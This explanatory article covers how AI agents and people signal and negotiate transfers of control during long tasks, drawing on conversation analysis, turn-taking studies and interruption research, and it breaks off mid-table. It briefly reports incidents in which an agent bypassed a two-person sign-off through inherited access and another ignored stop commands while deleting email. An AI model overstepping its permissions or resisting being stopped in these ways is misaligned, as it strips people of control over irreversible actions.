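# How AI agents should signal and negotiate transfers of control with humans

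## What it means to transfer control during a long task

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as code, a browser or an email account. A chatbot answers one message and waits for the next, whereas an agent may work for minutes or hours on a single request. During that time the agent decides most of the actions, but the person who set the task decides some of them, either because the agent has stopped to ask or because the person has interrupted. A transfer of control is a change in who decides the next action, and one long task can contain many.

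An agent that asks for confirmation too often becomes much less useful, but if it acts too freely, it risks doing something its user never wanted. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's problem as a choice between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control. The agent has to choose while allowing for slow replies and actions already under way.

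Suppose a small company keeps two customer lists, one from its shop and one from its support desk. The owner asks an agent to merge them and then email everyone whose address changed. The merge takes about 40 steps, including lining up the columns, finding customers who appear twice, and picking one postal address where the lists disagree. The owner can undo the merge because the agent has kept copies of the original files, but nobody can undo the emails. If the agent adopts a bad rule at step 12 for choosing between two addresses, the mistake does little harm until the first email goes out.

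### The working loop and the ways into it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The model works in a loop. It reads the request and everything it has learned so far, chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out and uses the result to choose the next one. When a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives this sequence only as an illustration, because the model chooses each step based on the last result. For the same reason, nobody can write out the 40 steps of the customer merge exactly before the agent starts.

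In the simplest case, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. If the agent wrongly believes that it knows enough, it will continue past the point where it should have asked, and the person will need another way to intervene. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, determines which ways are available.

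A person can intervene before the work begins by approving a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the files and proposes what it will do without editing anything, and the user can change the proposal before accepting it. Anthropic introduced the mode because users sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests when a task needs dozens of them. With plan approval, the person judges the overall approach instead of each step, and the more specific the plan is, the better this works. The owner of the customer lists could catch the bad address rule in a plan that spelled it out, but not in one that only said "merge duplicate records".

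During a task, a permission prompt can hold up an action until the user allows it. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to run freely, need approval or never run. For example, they can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Claude Code also has broader settings. In manual mode, the agent asks before file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, a separate automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so a user who keeps the default settings may see few prompts.

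The agent can also use a tool to put a question on the person's screen. A rule about a type of action triggers a permission prompt, whereas the agent asks a question when it judges that it is missing something. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent realises that it does not know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again.

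In the two remaining cases, the person intervenes, either by sending a message during the work or by pressing stop. Claude Code queues a message typed during work, and if tools are running, the agent reads it as soon as those calls finish, before its next step. The Escape key cancels the running call at once. If the agent sends all the emails with one tool call, a queued message such as "wait, some of these addresses are wrong" would reach it only after the last email had gone. Pressing Escape might stop some of the emails, provided the agent had not already passed the whole batch to an outside mail service.

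### Four transfers of control

These entry points serve four different transfers of control. The person *delegates* by handing a task to the agent, which then decides the next action. People delegate some kinds of work more readily than others. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, points out that a user might willingly hand over calendar scheduling but not the sending of email. The customer task combines both kinds of work in one sentence, and the owner may not have noticed.

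The agent *asks* when it gives the person one decision and expects to carry on afterwards. The answer returns control to the agent, so control changes hands twice in quick succession when a question goes well. The agent *hands back* when it stops deciding altogether, because it has finished or cannot go on. The person has much more to do after a hand-back than after a question. They only need to know about one customer to answer "which of these two addresses is current?", but they have to work out what state both lists are in to pick up an abandoned merge at step 25.

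Finally, the person *takes over*. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found two levels of this control. A user may pause or stop the agent, or may go further and work directly in its place, for example in the browser the agent was operating. They call only the pause or stop an interruption. In a wider sense, an interruption is any move one party makes while the other is still speaking or working, which includes a queued message even though it does not stop the agent.

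Who starts a transfer seems to matter. *Assistant or Actor?* cites work by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control, and more satisfied, when they choose to delegate. When the system initiates the delegation, they may react against it, as people do when they feel that someone has taken away a choice.

An agent can check in with a person without transferring control. A check-in is any point at which the agent stops or writes to the person to report, ask or seek approval. After a progress note such as "half the records matched", the agent remains in charge of the same decisions. But the same message can be read in several ways. "Merge finished, 312 addresses changed" might be a report before the agent goes on to send the emails, a request for permission to send them, or a return of control to the person.

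### Acting, deciding and stopping

In conversation, the person speaking is usually the one acting, has the right to finish, and can stop by falling silent. A listener can also stop the talk by starting to speak at a suitable place. During an agent's work, acting, having the right to finish, and being able to stop don't always go together, as at several moments in the customer task.

| Moment | Who is acting | Who has the right to decide | Who can stop the action |
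|---|---|---|---|
| The agent matches records | The agent | The agent, within the request | The owner, if the owner notices in time |
| The agent waits for approval to send | Nobody | The owner | Nothing is running |
| Emails go out after approval | The agent and the mail service | The owner, who has already decided | Perhaps the owner, and only for unsent emails |
| The owner corrects the list by hand | The owner | The owner | The owner |

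The right to decide is the hardest of the three to observe. Mirsky and colleagues note that people tend to be much less explicit about authority than about the outcome they want. They also divide authority into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying it out. A user may grant the early stages but expect to keep the consequential choices. AI companies use a similar division. Drawing on public sources, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that people there still set the higher-level direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, while agents do large pieces of the work.

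Technical access is a poor guide to who has the right to decide. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of documented incidents, describes an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's access and so bypassed a sign-off that should have needed two people. A person can also have every right to decide and still be unable to stop the action. One user's repeated stop commands did not halt an agent that was deleting her email, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. Wang and colleagues observe that in cases like hers, people cannot halt an agent through the channel they use to instruct it.

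The same gap affects limits that the person sets beforehand. "Don't email anyone until I've looked" influences the model alongside its other instructions, whereas a permission setting that blocks the mail tool works even if the model tries to send an email. Long tasks weaken the instruction further. When a session outgrows the text the model can hold, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. It advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that loads at the start of each session.

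### What conversation analysis can offer

People pass the right to speak back and forth all day, mostly without trouble and without discussing it. Conversation analysis studies recorded interaction to find out how they do it. The field developed in sociology in the 1960s, through what *Conversation Analysis* (1990) describes as an intense collaboration among Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson.

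Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson worked from audio recordings of naturally occurring conversations, which they transcribed in unusual detail. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), they use a double slash to mark the exact point where a second speaker comes in over the first, and an equals sign to show that one piece of talk follows another with no gap. Conversation analysis also has a strict rule of evidence. *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk*, a study of silences in psychotherapy, states that only what the participants make observable to each other counts.

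Analysts following that rule would have to guess what people mean if people didn't constantly show one another how they have understood things. In an example from a Cambridge University Press chapter also titled *Conversation Analysis*, A tells B, "Someone just vandalized my car." A may be complaining, asking for help or explaining a late arrival. B has to respond right away, and sympathy, an offer of help or forgiveness would each show a different reading. If B has misread the remark, A can see this and correct it in the next turn. Analysts can use the same evidence, looking at each turn to find out how the participants understood the one before it. Sacks and colleagues called this a "proof procedure".

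Van Burgsteden (2023) explains in *Next-turn proof procedure* that "proof" is too strong a word for what a reply shows about how someone understood the previous turn. A turn has a meaning even if nobody replies, and people sometimes reply to avoid the point. In one courtroom recording, a lawyer suggests to a witness that she knew the defendant was interested in her. She answers only that the defendant asked how she had been. Her reply shows how she chose to deal with the question, but it does not prove how she understood it.

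The method suits agents partly because it does not require a theory of what goes on inside either party. An analyst can ask how the agent treated the owner's last message without deciding whether a language model understands anything. Lucy Suchman set a precedent in the 1980s, when she used recordings of people struggling with a complex photocopier's help system to argue against designs that treated human action as the execution of a plan. People used plans as one resource among others and worked out what to do from their circumstances. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 later studies in this tradition, on technologies including robots, conversational interfaces and self-driving vehicles, and identifies miscommunication as one of the main themes.

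The main doubt about treating an agent's work as a turn is its length. In conversation a turn may be a word or a sentence, while an agent's turn may be an hour of actions with two lines of text at the end. Length alone does not rule out the comparison. Sacks and colleagues compared conversation with meetings and debates, and observed that turns grow longer as participants fix more of the order of speaking in advance. An approved plan also fixes much in advance, so a long stretch of work after it is not so strange. Schegloff, in *Discourse, Pragmatics, Conversation, Analysis*, counts even a lecture as interaction, though one person does nearly all the talking. But a lecturer can see the audience and may change tone when a joke gets no laugh, whereas the owner of the customer lists may be away while the agent works and unable to react.

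A design workshop that Landgrebe (2011) analysed in *Intersubjectivity* is closer to the agent's situation. Participants were busy with different activities and could not constantly follow one another's work. They did not always clear up misunderstandings immediately, and some turned into vague design concepts that the group had to sort out later.

The rule about observable evidence also becomes awkward to apply. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result, a fuller record than any tape of a conversation, but the owner may have read only two messages. An analyst who treated the whole log as if the owner had seen it would be studying an interaction that never took place. To apply the method properly, researchers would need to know what was on the owner's screen and when the owner looked at it.

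In conversation, revealing a misunderstanding does very little harm. Suppose the agent writes, "Merge finished, 312 addresses changed, emails next," and the owner types "ok", meaning only that the message has arrived. The agent takes "ok" as approval and sends the emails. That action reveals the misunderstanding, just as B's reply does in the story of the car. The owner can correct it in the usual way by saying, "No, I wanted to check the list first," but by then 312 customers have the email.

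## How speakers take turns, and where an agent's work can change hands

An agent that reports "Merge finished, 312 addresses changed" has not told the owner of the customer lists who should act next. People in conversation have to settle who goes next every few seconds, and they usually do it without discussing it. Sacks and colleagues used a short set of rules to explain how.

### Who speaks next

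A speaker builds a turn out of units, which can be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. The speaker has the right to finish one unit. The point where that unit could be complete is a transition-relevance place, where another person may start, even if the speaker turns out to have more to say. If a diner says, "I'll have the soup, and some bread if you have any," the waiter could have come in after "soup".

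At each transition-relevance place, three rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, for example by asking that person a question, that person must speak and nobody else has the right to.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.

If the speaker does continue, the same rules apply at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until someone else takes over.

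The rules apply in order, so a speaker who wants to choose the next speaker has to do it before the unit ends. After that, anyone may come in. A listener who wants the turn has to start before the speaker goes on. A speaker who finishes without choosing anyone and hears no reply can still select the listener by adding "isn't it?" or "don't you agree?" Sacks and colleagues treat such tags as a way to get out of a turn and to repair a handover that didn't happen.

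The rules also affect what a silence means. When a speaker asks a particular person a question, others hear any silence that follows as that person's delay in answering. When the speaker has selected nobody, talk can lapse. In one transcript, two people chatting about hiking boots fall silent for 14 seconds, then one compliments the other's sweater, and they fall silent again for 90 seconds.

When an agent reports "Merge finished, 312 addresses changed", it doesn't select a next speaker. Under the turn-taking rules, the owner may reply, and if the owner doesn't, the agent may continue, which here means sending the emails. If the agent adds "Shall I send the emails?", it selects the owner, and silence then counts as a missing answer instead of permission to continue. This difference matters little in talk because a listener who objects can speak at the next transition-relevance place. Sacks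 and colleagues note that a listener in a two-person conversation can safely let one pass because they are sure to get a turn at some point. The owner of the lists will get another turn too, but perhaps too late to stop the emails. An agent that followed the rules of conversation exactly would therefore be too free to continue. An agent should explicitly select the person and wait for an answer before taking a step that nobody can undo.

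### Planning a reply before the turn ends

Speakers apply these rules very quickly. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, studied ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to those with many millions of speakers. In all ten, people avoided talking over one another and kept the silences between turns short. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that these speakers took an average of 208 milliseconds to start answering yes/no questions, with Japanese speakers the fastest at 7 and Danish speakers the slowest at 469. In every language, answers came sooner when they confirmed what the questioner had asked, when they included a nod or other visible response, and when the questioner was looking at the person answering.

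Other samples give different averages. *Human turn-taking development* reports that a later study of 24 languages found a mean gap of only 59 milliseconds. In recordings of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, about half of the silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in the same recordings, though from only 62 pairs and with different methods. This research does not give designers a single number for the natural pause.

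Even the slower averages leave little time to think. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) compares the typical gap of about 200 milliseconds with laboratory measurements of how long people need to prepare speech. It takes about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture and about 1,500 to start a simple sentence describing a scene. If people waited for the other speaker to finish before planning a reply, they would usually answer much later than they do, so they must begin planning while the other person is still speaking.

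To time their replies, listeners need projection, a forecast of when and how the current turn will end. Grammar helps early on, since a turn that begins with "if" will probably need a second clause. Near the end, intonation and a lengthened last syllable show that the speaker is about to stop. In Levinson and Torreira's model, a listener prepares the reply early, holds it back, and starts speaking on hearing these final cues.

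They describe a quiz experiment that tested whether people start planning an answer before the question ends. Some participants heard "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" and others heard a version with "007" at the end. Brain recordings showed signs of speech planning within half a second of when participants could know the answer. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, adds that answers came about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue was early.

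Meyer's review supports the main idea, with two qualifications. First, people don't always plan as early as they can. In one experiment, speakers could see from the start which four objects they would have to describe, but they mostly began planning when their partner was about to name the last of four other objects. Waiting may save them from holding a finished sentence in memory. Second, many quick changes of speaker don't count as replies. In a corpus of German conversation, 23% of the stretches of speech were short responses such as "uhu", and speakers often talked in parallel instead of answering each other piece by piece.

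An agent can help its owner by forecasting when it will need a decision. If it writes, "Once I've found the duplicates, I'll need you to choose which list's address to keep," the owner can think about the choice or look up the answer while the agent is still working, instead of starting only after it has stopped.

### Robots that predict the end of a turn

Most conversational systems have relied on silence instead of projection. They wait until the person has been silent for a fixed time, then treat the turn as over and start preparing a reply. A short wait cuts people off when they pause to think, and lengthening it slows every reply.

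Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, gave a robot two models that predict turn endings. One works on text and estimates after each word how likely the turn is to be complete. It can identify "I would like to order a" as unfinished, but an order for a burger, some fries and a milkshake could end in several places. The other works on sound and predicts, several times a second, which of the two speakers will be talking over the next two seconds. The robot also prepared tentative replies while the person was still speaking, and dropped them if the person went on to say something sufficiently different.

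Thirty-nine native English speakers each talked for seven minutes with this robot and seven with a conventional one, which waited for about a second of silence before speaking. The researchers chose ethical dilemmas as the topic because people pause a lot when they have to think. Afterwards, the participants listened to the recordings and marked where they felt the robot had not let them speak.

| | With prediction | With a silence threshold |
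|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 1.5 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Share of robot turns that interrupted the person | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Participants who preferred it | 27 | 9 |

The remaining three participants had no preference. A silence threshold normally forces a choice between speed and politeness, so improving both is a substantial result. But the robots differed in other ways. Participants could interrupt the predictive robot but not the conventional one, which showed a red light when it wasn't listening. Preparing replies early also accounts for some of the gain in speed. The study therefore shows that the whole system worked better, but not how much the predictions alone contributed. Participants did not rate the predictive robot as significantly faster, although it was. Some who preferred the conventional robot said the red light helped them pace the conversation, so a plain signal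 may sometimes suit people better than humanlike timing.

Prediction is harder outside the laboratory. Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, put a robot in a Japanese shopping mall to give directions. They ran a conventional system on one day and a predictive system on another, with 15 visitors rating each. With the predictive system, the average response time fell from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds and visitors found the conversation smoother, but they rated it significantly better on only three of 15 questions. Differences between the two days may also have affected the results. The predictive system's sound model decided only 51% of the turn endings, and the robot fell back on the conventional speech recogniser for the rest.

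### What typed messages and silent work leave out

An agent that takes typed instructions has no such problem with endings, because the person presses Enter to end a turn. Levinson and Torreira compare an older theory of turn-taking, in which the speaker alone signals when the turn is over, to two-way radio, where one party says "over". They reject the theory as an account of conversation, but it describes typed chat quite well.

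With typing, though, the two parties lose their shared sense of time. In speech, people draw conclusions from delays of well under a second, and gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers. Levinson and Torreira describe a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and supplies the answer himself, "Probably not."

Delays in a connection make such conclusions unreliable. Seuren, Wherton and colleagues (2021), in *Whose turn is it anyway?*, compared recordings from both ends of 25 video consultations in British health services. In one, a nurse asked a patient about his medication over a connection with a delay of about 750 milliseconds each way. He answered almost at once, but the nurse heard no answer for 1.2 seconds, so she repeated her question and talked over his reply when it arrived. The researchers collected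 130 silences that existed, or seemed significant, only because of the delay. When an answer was due, speakers nearly always acted as if the other person had failed to respond, and none of them identified the delay as the cause.

If a delay of less than a second can mislead two people who are looking at each other, an agent can learn almost nothing from a 20-minute wait for a typed reply. The owner may be reading the list, doubting it, or serving a customer in the shop, so an agent that treats the silence as agreement is guessing.

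When an agent works without writing anything, the owner similarly can't tell from its actions so far when it will finish. The first half of a sentence limits how the sentence can end, but a half-finished series of tool calls doesn't limit what follows, because the agent chooses each step only after seeing the last result. Progress signals, or an agreement made before the work starts, can help the owner predict when the agent will finish.

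### Asking for a long turn

Speakers can make such agreements in conversation. A speaker is ordinarily entitled to one unit at a time, which is too little for a story, so a storyteller uses a preface to ask for a longer turn. In one of Levinson and Torreira's examples, a speaker mentions having forgotten to tell the listener "the two best things" that happened that day. The listener says "Oh super" and asks what they were. The speaker then reports a good mark in a maths test and an athletic award. The preface gets the speaker a longer turn and helps the listener project its ending. After hearing about the maths mark, the listener knows that one more thing is to come.

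*Do frequency and frequency-related measures signal turn completion?* explains that once a listener agrees to hear a story, ordinary turn-taking stops for the length of the story. The listener can still ask a question or make a comment, and normal turn-taking then resumes briefly while the storyteller responds, before the story continues.

The listener also helps the storyteller keep the turn. At points where the storyteller could have finished, the listener says "mm hm", which passes up the chance to take a full turn. Guardiola and Bertrand (2013), in *Interactional convergence in conversational storytelling*, observe that storytellers expect such responses, whether general or specific to the story. A longer contribution can disrupt the telling. *How is emotional resonance achieved in storytellings of sadness/distress?* analyses a recording in which a man introduces "a sad story" about his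 father's early career, adds "if we got the time", and gets a go-ahead from his brother. A listener then talks at some length about how long diplomatic training takes. When the storyteller resumes, he has serious trouble finding a word. One case can't show that the comment caused the trouble, but people often lose their place when interrupted.

Approving a plan before a long run looks much like agreeing to hear a story. Once the owner agrees, the agent can work through many steps without offering control at each one. A good plan also makes clear where it will end. "I'll line up the columns, find the duplicates, settle the addresses and then show you the result" lets the owner work out how far the agent has got, just as the "two best things" let the listener follow the story's progress. The owner can interrupt with a question without cancelling the plan.

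The comparison works less well for "mm hm". A listener renews the permission every few seconds with almost no effort, because the listener is already paying attention. The owner may approve the plan and go back to the shop, so that one approval has to last for the whole merge. The agent could ask for a click after each part, but that would interrupt the owner with the repeated requests that plan approval is meant to replace.

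*Being right vs. getting it right*, a study of psychotherapy, distinguishes alignment from affiliation. A listener who aligns supports the storyteller's right to a long turn, while one who affiliates also supports the storyteller's attitude to the events. A listener can let a story run without agreeing with it. Similarly, the owner may approve "merge the duplicate records, then email everyone affected" to get the work started, without having accepted any particular rule for choosing between addresses. An agent would be wrong to treat this approval as agreement with its later choices.

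### Breakpoints in two tasks

A long agent run still needs places where control can change hands. In conversation, speakers can change where a unit of speech could be complete. The nearest equivalent in work is a breakpoint, a boundary between parts of a task, where stopping is less disruptive than partway through one. Most of the research on breakpoints concerns people at computers. Bailey and Konstan (2006) give the usual reasoning: finishing one task frees mental resources that the next has not yet taken up, so an interruption then should do less damage.

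In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey first looked for breakpoints by showing 25 people screen recordings of three tasks and asking them to mark the large steps on one viewing and the small steps on another. Agreement ranged from 60% to 80%. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be at boundaries many people had marked, and the worst would be in the middle of steps few people agreed on.

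Sixteen students then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a video clip and finding a publication on the web. During some tasks, a news story filled the screen and the student had to choose a title for it. The story appeared at a moment predicted to be best for an interruption, at one predicted to be worst, or at random. In a fourth condition, no story appeared. While correcting a document, for example, a student might see the story just after finishing a correction or halfway through typing one.

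Interruptions at the predicted best moments caused less annoyance, frustration and time pressure than those at the worst moments, and students rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work. The size of the effect on annoyance is unclear. The paper's introduction gives a 56% reduction from the worst moments to the best, but its results section gives a 56% increase from the best to the worst, which would be a reduction of about 36%.

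The study also found no significant effect of timing on how long the tasks took or how quickly students got back to them, though the software recorded events only to the nearest second and could have missed small differences. The best moments clearly worked better than the worst, but they worked reliably better than random moments only on time pressure. This suggests that an agent could gain a good deal just by avoiding bad moments. Some of the effect of the bad moments may have come from the study's design, since a full-screen message in the middle of a video hid what the student was trying to watch.

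Other experiments did find effects on performance. In *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000), Microsoft researchers found that messages lengthened the task more when they arrived while people were evaluating something than when they arrived at other stages. Messages unrelated to the task also took longer to deal with and to recover from. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people were more likely to forget what they were searching for if they were interrupted early in the search. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) summarises the wider research as showing that interruptions typically affect speed, errors and mood, and that waiting for a better moment reduces the harm.

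None of these experiments involved an agent with a long task of its own. When such an agent needs an answer, the breakpoints in its task may not coincide with those in the person's. The agent may have just finished finding duplicates while the owner is halfway through adding up the day's takings. In conversation, by contrast, the other person is usually already listening at a transition-relevance place.

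Interruptions also affect people and agents differently. A person loses concentration and may forget a goal, while an agent that stops partway through a step may leave files only partly changed. A good moment for a transfer would fall at a breakpoint in both the person's task and the agent's, but the agent can usually detect only its own. In Adamczyk and Bailey's study, the experimenter watched each student's screen and sent the interruption by hand, whereas an agent in a terminal window can't see what else its owner is doing.

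Adamczyk and Bailey suggested that software could hold a message until the user reached a suitable moment, within a time limit that depended on the message. An agent could do the same with its questions. The limit would be the last point at which an answer could still prevent harm. Until then, the agent could leave the question where the owner will see it and continue with anything that is easy to undo.

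### Breakpoints in the customer list

Suppose that the agent lines up the columns in steps 1 to 5, finds duplicate customers in steps 6 to 11, chooses a rule for conflicting addresses at step 12, and applies it in steps 13 to 40. The emails follow. The main breakpoints would then be these:

| Breakpoint | State of the work | What an answer from the owner could change |
|---|---|---|
| After step 5 | The columns match | The way the agent has paired the columns |
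| After step 11 | The agent has found the duplicates but has not chosen between addresses | The address rule, before it affects any record |
| Between customers in steps 13 to 40 | Some records follow the rule and others do not yet | The rule, but the agent would have to redo the earlier records |
| After step 40 | The merge is complete and no email has gone out | Anything, because the agent still has the original files |
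| Between batches of emails | Some customers have the email | Only the emails that remain |

The last row applies only if the agent sends the emails in batches instead of with one tool call, so the tool's design partly determines where the owner can take over.

Settling the address rule at the boundary after step 11 takes the least work, because the owner has one decision to make and the agent has nothing to redo. But the owner may find the question abstract at that point, and may notice a bad rule more easily after step 40, when there are 312 actual changes to check, though checking them takes longer. If the owner is busy in the shop at step 11, the agent can reasonably leave the question on the screen, choose a provisional rule and finish the merge, but the emails have to wait if the owner is still busy after step 40.

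## How an agent shows that it is working, waiting or finished

While the emails are on hold, the owner may come back from the shop and glance at the screen. It may look the same, with nothing moving, whether the agent is waiting for approval, still merging records, stuck on a locked file or finished. A pause in conversation creates a smaller version of this problem, because the listener has to work out whether the speaker is done or thinking.

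### Keeping and giving up a turn

The psychologist Starkey Duncan looked for the signs that listeners use. In 1972 he published an analysis of two 19-minute conversations, for which he had transcribed the speech, intonation and body movements in detail. He found six cues that tended to appear where a speaker gave up the turn:

- a rise or fall in pitch at the end of a phrase, instead of a level tone
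- a drawn-out final or stressed syllable
- the end of a grammatical clause
- a stock phrase such as "you know" or "or something"
- a drop in pitch or loudness on such a phrase
- the end of a hand gesture

These cues allow the listener to take the turn but don't oblige them to. Listeners tried to take it 17% of the time when the speaker showed two cues together, and 33% of the time when the speaker showed three. Duncan also found what he called an attempt-suppressing cue, a hand gesture still in progress, which in his model overrides all the cues for giving up the turn.

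Duncan thought that each extra cue made the listener more likely to try to take the turn, but he had little evidence for the higher numbers of cues. Speakers showed all six cues only twice, and the listener tried to take the turn on one of those occasions. Geoffrey Beattie later pointed out that without that single attempt, the correlation would not have been statistically significant. Gravano found a similar steady rise in attempts with seven cues in speakers' voices and grammar, in a larger collection of American conversations recorded while people worked on tasks together.

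Gaze seems to matter too. Adam Kendon reported in 1967 that when speakers ended an utterance looking at the listener, the listener took over without a pause 71% of the time. When they ended it looking elsewhere, the listener was late or silent 71% of the time. He took these figures from only two of the seven conversations he recorded.

Kendrick, Holler and Levinson (2023), in *Turn-taking in human face-to-face interaction is multimodal*, tested both accounts on ten conversations between people wearing eye-tracking glasses. Using only the audio, they identified 2,131 points where a turn could have been complete, then checked what the speaker's eyes and hands were doing. The turn passed to someone else at 48% of the points where the speaker was looking at the listener and 33% of those where the speaker was looking away. It passed at 44% of the points where the speaker had made no gesture and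 25% of those where the speaker was preparing or making one.

In one of their recordings, a woman wonders aloud whether a researcher ever checked what it was like to film "themselves juggling for two minutes". Her sentence could end there, but her hands are still miming the juggling, and her listener waits. She then acts out someone who can't be bothered, and the listener speaks only after she finishes the act.

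These results suggest that people signal "I haven't finished" more reliably than "your turn". A speaker who looks at the listener may be offering the turn, or just checking that the listener is following. Looking away and gesturing each kept their effect when the researchers analysed them together, but combining them had no effect beyond their separate effects. Kendrick and colleagues concluded that they had not found the additive effect Duncan's model predicts. This is weak evidence against the model, because two effects that simply added together would produce roughly this result.

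People on the telephone cannot use gaze or gesture, yet several studies found that the gaps between turns were no longer than in face-to-face talk. Fillers may partly explain this. Beattie's research suggests that an "um" or "er" can hold a speaker's turn for up to about 600 milliseconds by showing that the speaker is still planning what to say.

Speakers don't have to produce these cues on purpose. People gesture partly because they are still putting a thought into words, so a moving hand is good evidence that more is coming. By contrast, an agent's model or the software around it has to produce a status message separately from the work, and can get it wrong.

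### Giving the cues to robots

Gabriel Skantze's review *Turn-taking in Conversational Systems and Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) covers the words, intonation, breathing, gaze and gestures that people use to manage turns in conversation, and that robots could use too. Researchers have mostly worked on detecting these cues in the user's speech. *Automatic Evaluation of Turn-taking Cues in Conversational Speech Synthesis* (2023) points out that synthetic voices typically give developers no control over such cues, so a robot can sound finished when it has more to say.

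Developers can control a robot's gaze more easily. The software in *Knowing Where to Look* (2022) uses the text a robot is about to speak to plan where it will look. The robot looks away during any pause longer than 800 milliseconds and looks back at the user when it asks a question. When the user is not meant to reply, the robot looks away about two seconds before the end of the utterance. It keeps the turn by default and gives it up only when the program has marked the utterance as yielding the turn, so someone has to decide for each utterance whether the user should speak next.

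The predictive robot that Skantze and Irfan tested also ran its own synthetic voice through the sound model it used on the user's speech, to find pauses where a listener might think it had finished. After "I am a huge fan of action movies", the model predicted that the robot would keep talking, so the robot didn't need to look away. After the robot's next phrase, the model predicted that the user might start speaking, so the robot looked away. The conventional robot looked away at every pause, and four participants found its red light distracting.

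The study did not isolate the effect of these eye movements, and Kendrick and colleagues mention experiments with virtual agents that did not support the usual account of gaze. Comparisons across the field are also difficult because 72% of the studies reviewed in *A Survey of Recent Advances on Turn-taking Modeling in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) did not compare their methods with earlier ones.

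### Updates from an assistant in a car

A glance or an "um" can cover a pause of a second or so, but an agent may be busy for much longer. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant should report its progress or stay silent until it has an answer. They recruited 45 people aged 18 to 64 from a car company, and each sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and read requests aloud. One request was for the fastest route to an address in an email, with a charging stop if the battery would drop below 10%. In half the tasks, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

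Both versions of the assistant acknowledged the request with a click and an on-screen message that it was planning. The silent version then gave no more output until its final answer. The other version spoke and displayed an update every five seconds, such as that it had found a contact's address in an email or started checking the battery, and its final answer was shorter. The researchers scripted both versions to finish at the same time, after 26 seconds for a three-step task and 45 seconds for a six-step one. Each participant did eight tasks, one for each combination of version, task length and whether they were steering.

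Participants rated the version with updates about 1.2 points faster than the silent version on a seven-point scale, although both took the same time. The silent version's average speed rating fell from 4.10 on the shorter task to 3.62 on the longer one, while the rating with updates fell only from 5.19 to 4.97. Updates also raised trust by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and moderately improved ratings of the overall experience.

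Participants rated their workload about four points lower out of 100 with the extra messages, mainly because they felt less frustrated. The researchers had expected workload to increase. Mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly. Steering made no consistent difference to these results, but the researchers relied on ratings and did not assess how well people kept the car in its lane, so lower frustration may not mean safer driving.

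The silent version lacked both a sign of progress and information about what the assistant had found. Kirmayr and colleagues did not test updates without content, such as "working on it", because earlier experiments had already shown that such fillers make a wait feel shorter. They argue that updates with content are better, since an assistant can show that it has heard a request without showing that it has understood it. The experiment did not compare the two kinds of update, but the argument is plausible, because a driver who hears that the assistant has picked the wrong Bergheim can object before the route starts.

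In interviews afterwards, participants said they would want less detail once the assistant had proved reliable, particularly for tasks it had done before. Some wanted it to remember their answers and ask fewer questions. However much they trusted it, they wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, and most wanted checks along the way when a mistake could have serious consequences. "With emails, a lot can go wrong," one said. Another was happy for the assistant to choose the faster McDonald's without asking.

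The participants made these predictions after about an hour in the study, and nobody has followed them through months of use to see what they would switch off. Still, their distinction would suit the owner of the customer lists. After several good merges, the owner could reasonably do without progress notes, but should still see the request for approval before the emails go out, because a record of successful merges is weak evidence that this batch is correct.

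### Five states to keep apart

Products differ widely in how much of their work they report. Kirmayr and colleagues describe Cursor, a coding tool, as working almost silently until it finishes, while Manus, a general-purpose agent, narrates each step. Perplexity, a search tool, previews its steps but doesn't show the intermediate results. Even an agent that narrates everything can leave its user unsure whether it is waiting for them to act.

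An agent should make at least five states easy to tell apart. For the customer lists, its messages might look like this:

| State | What the owner must be able to infer | Example |
|---|---|---|
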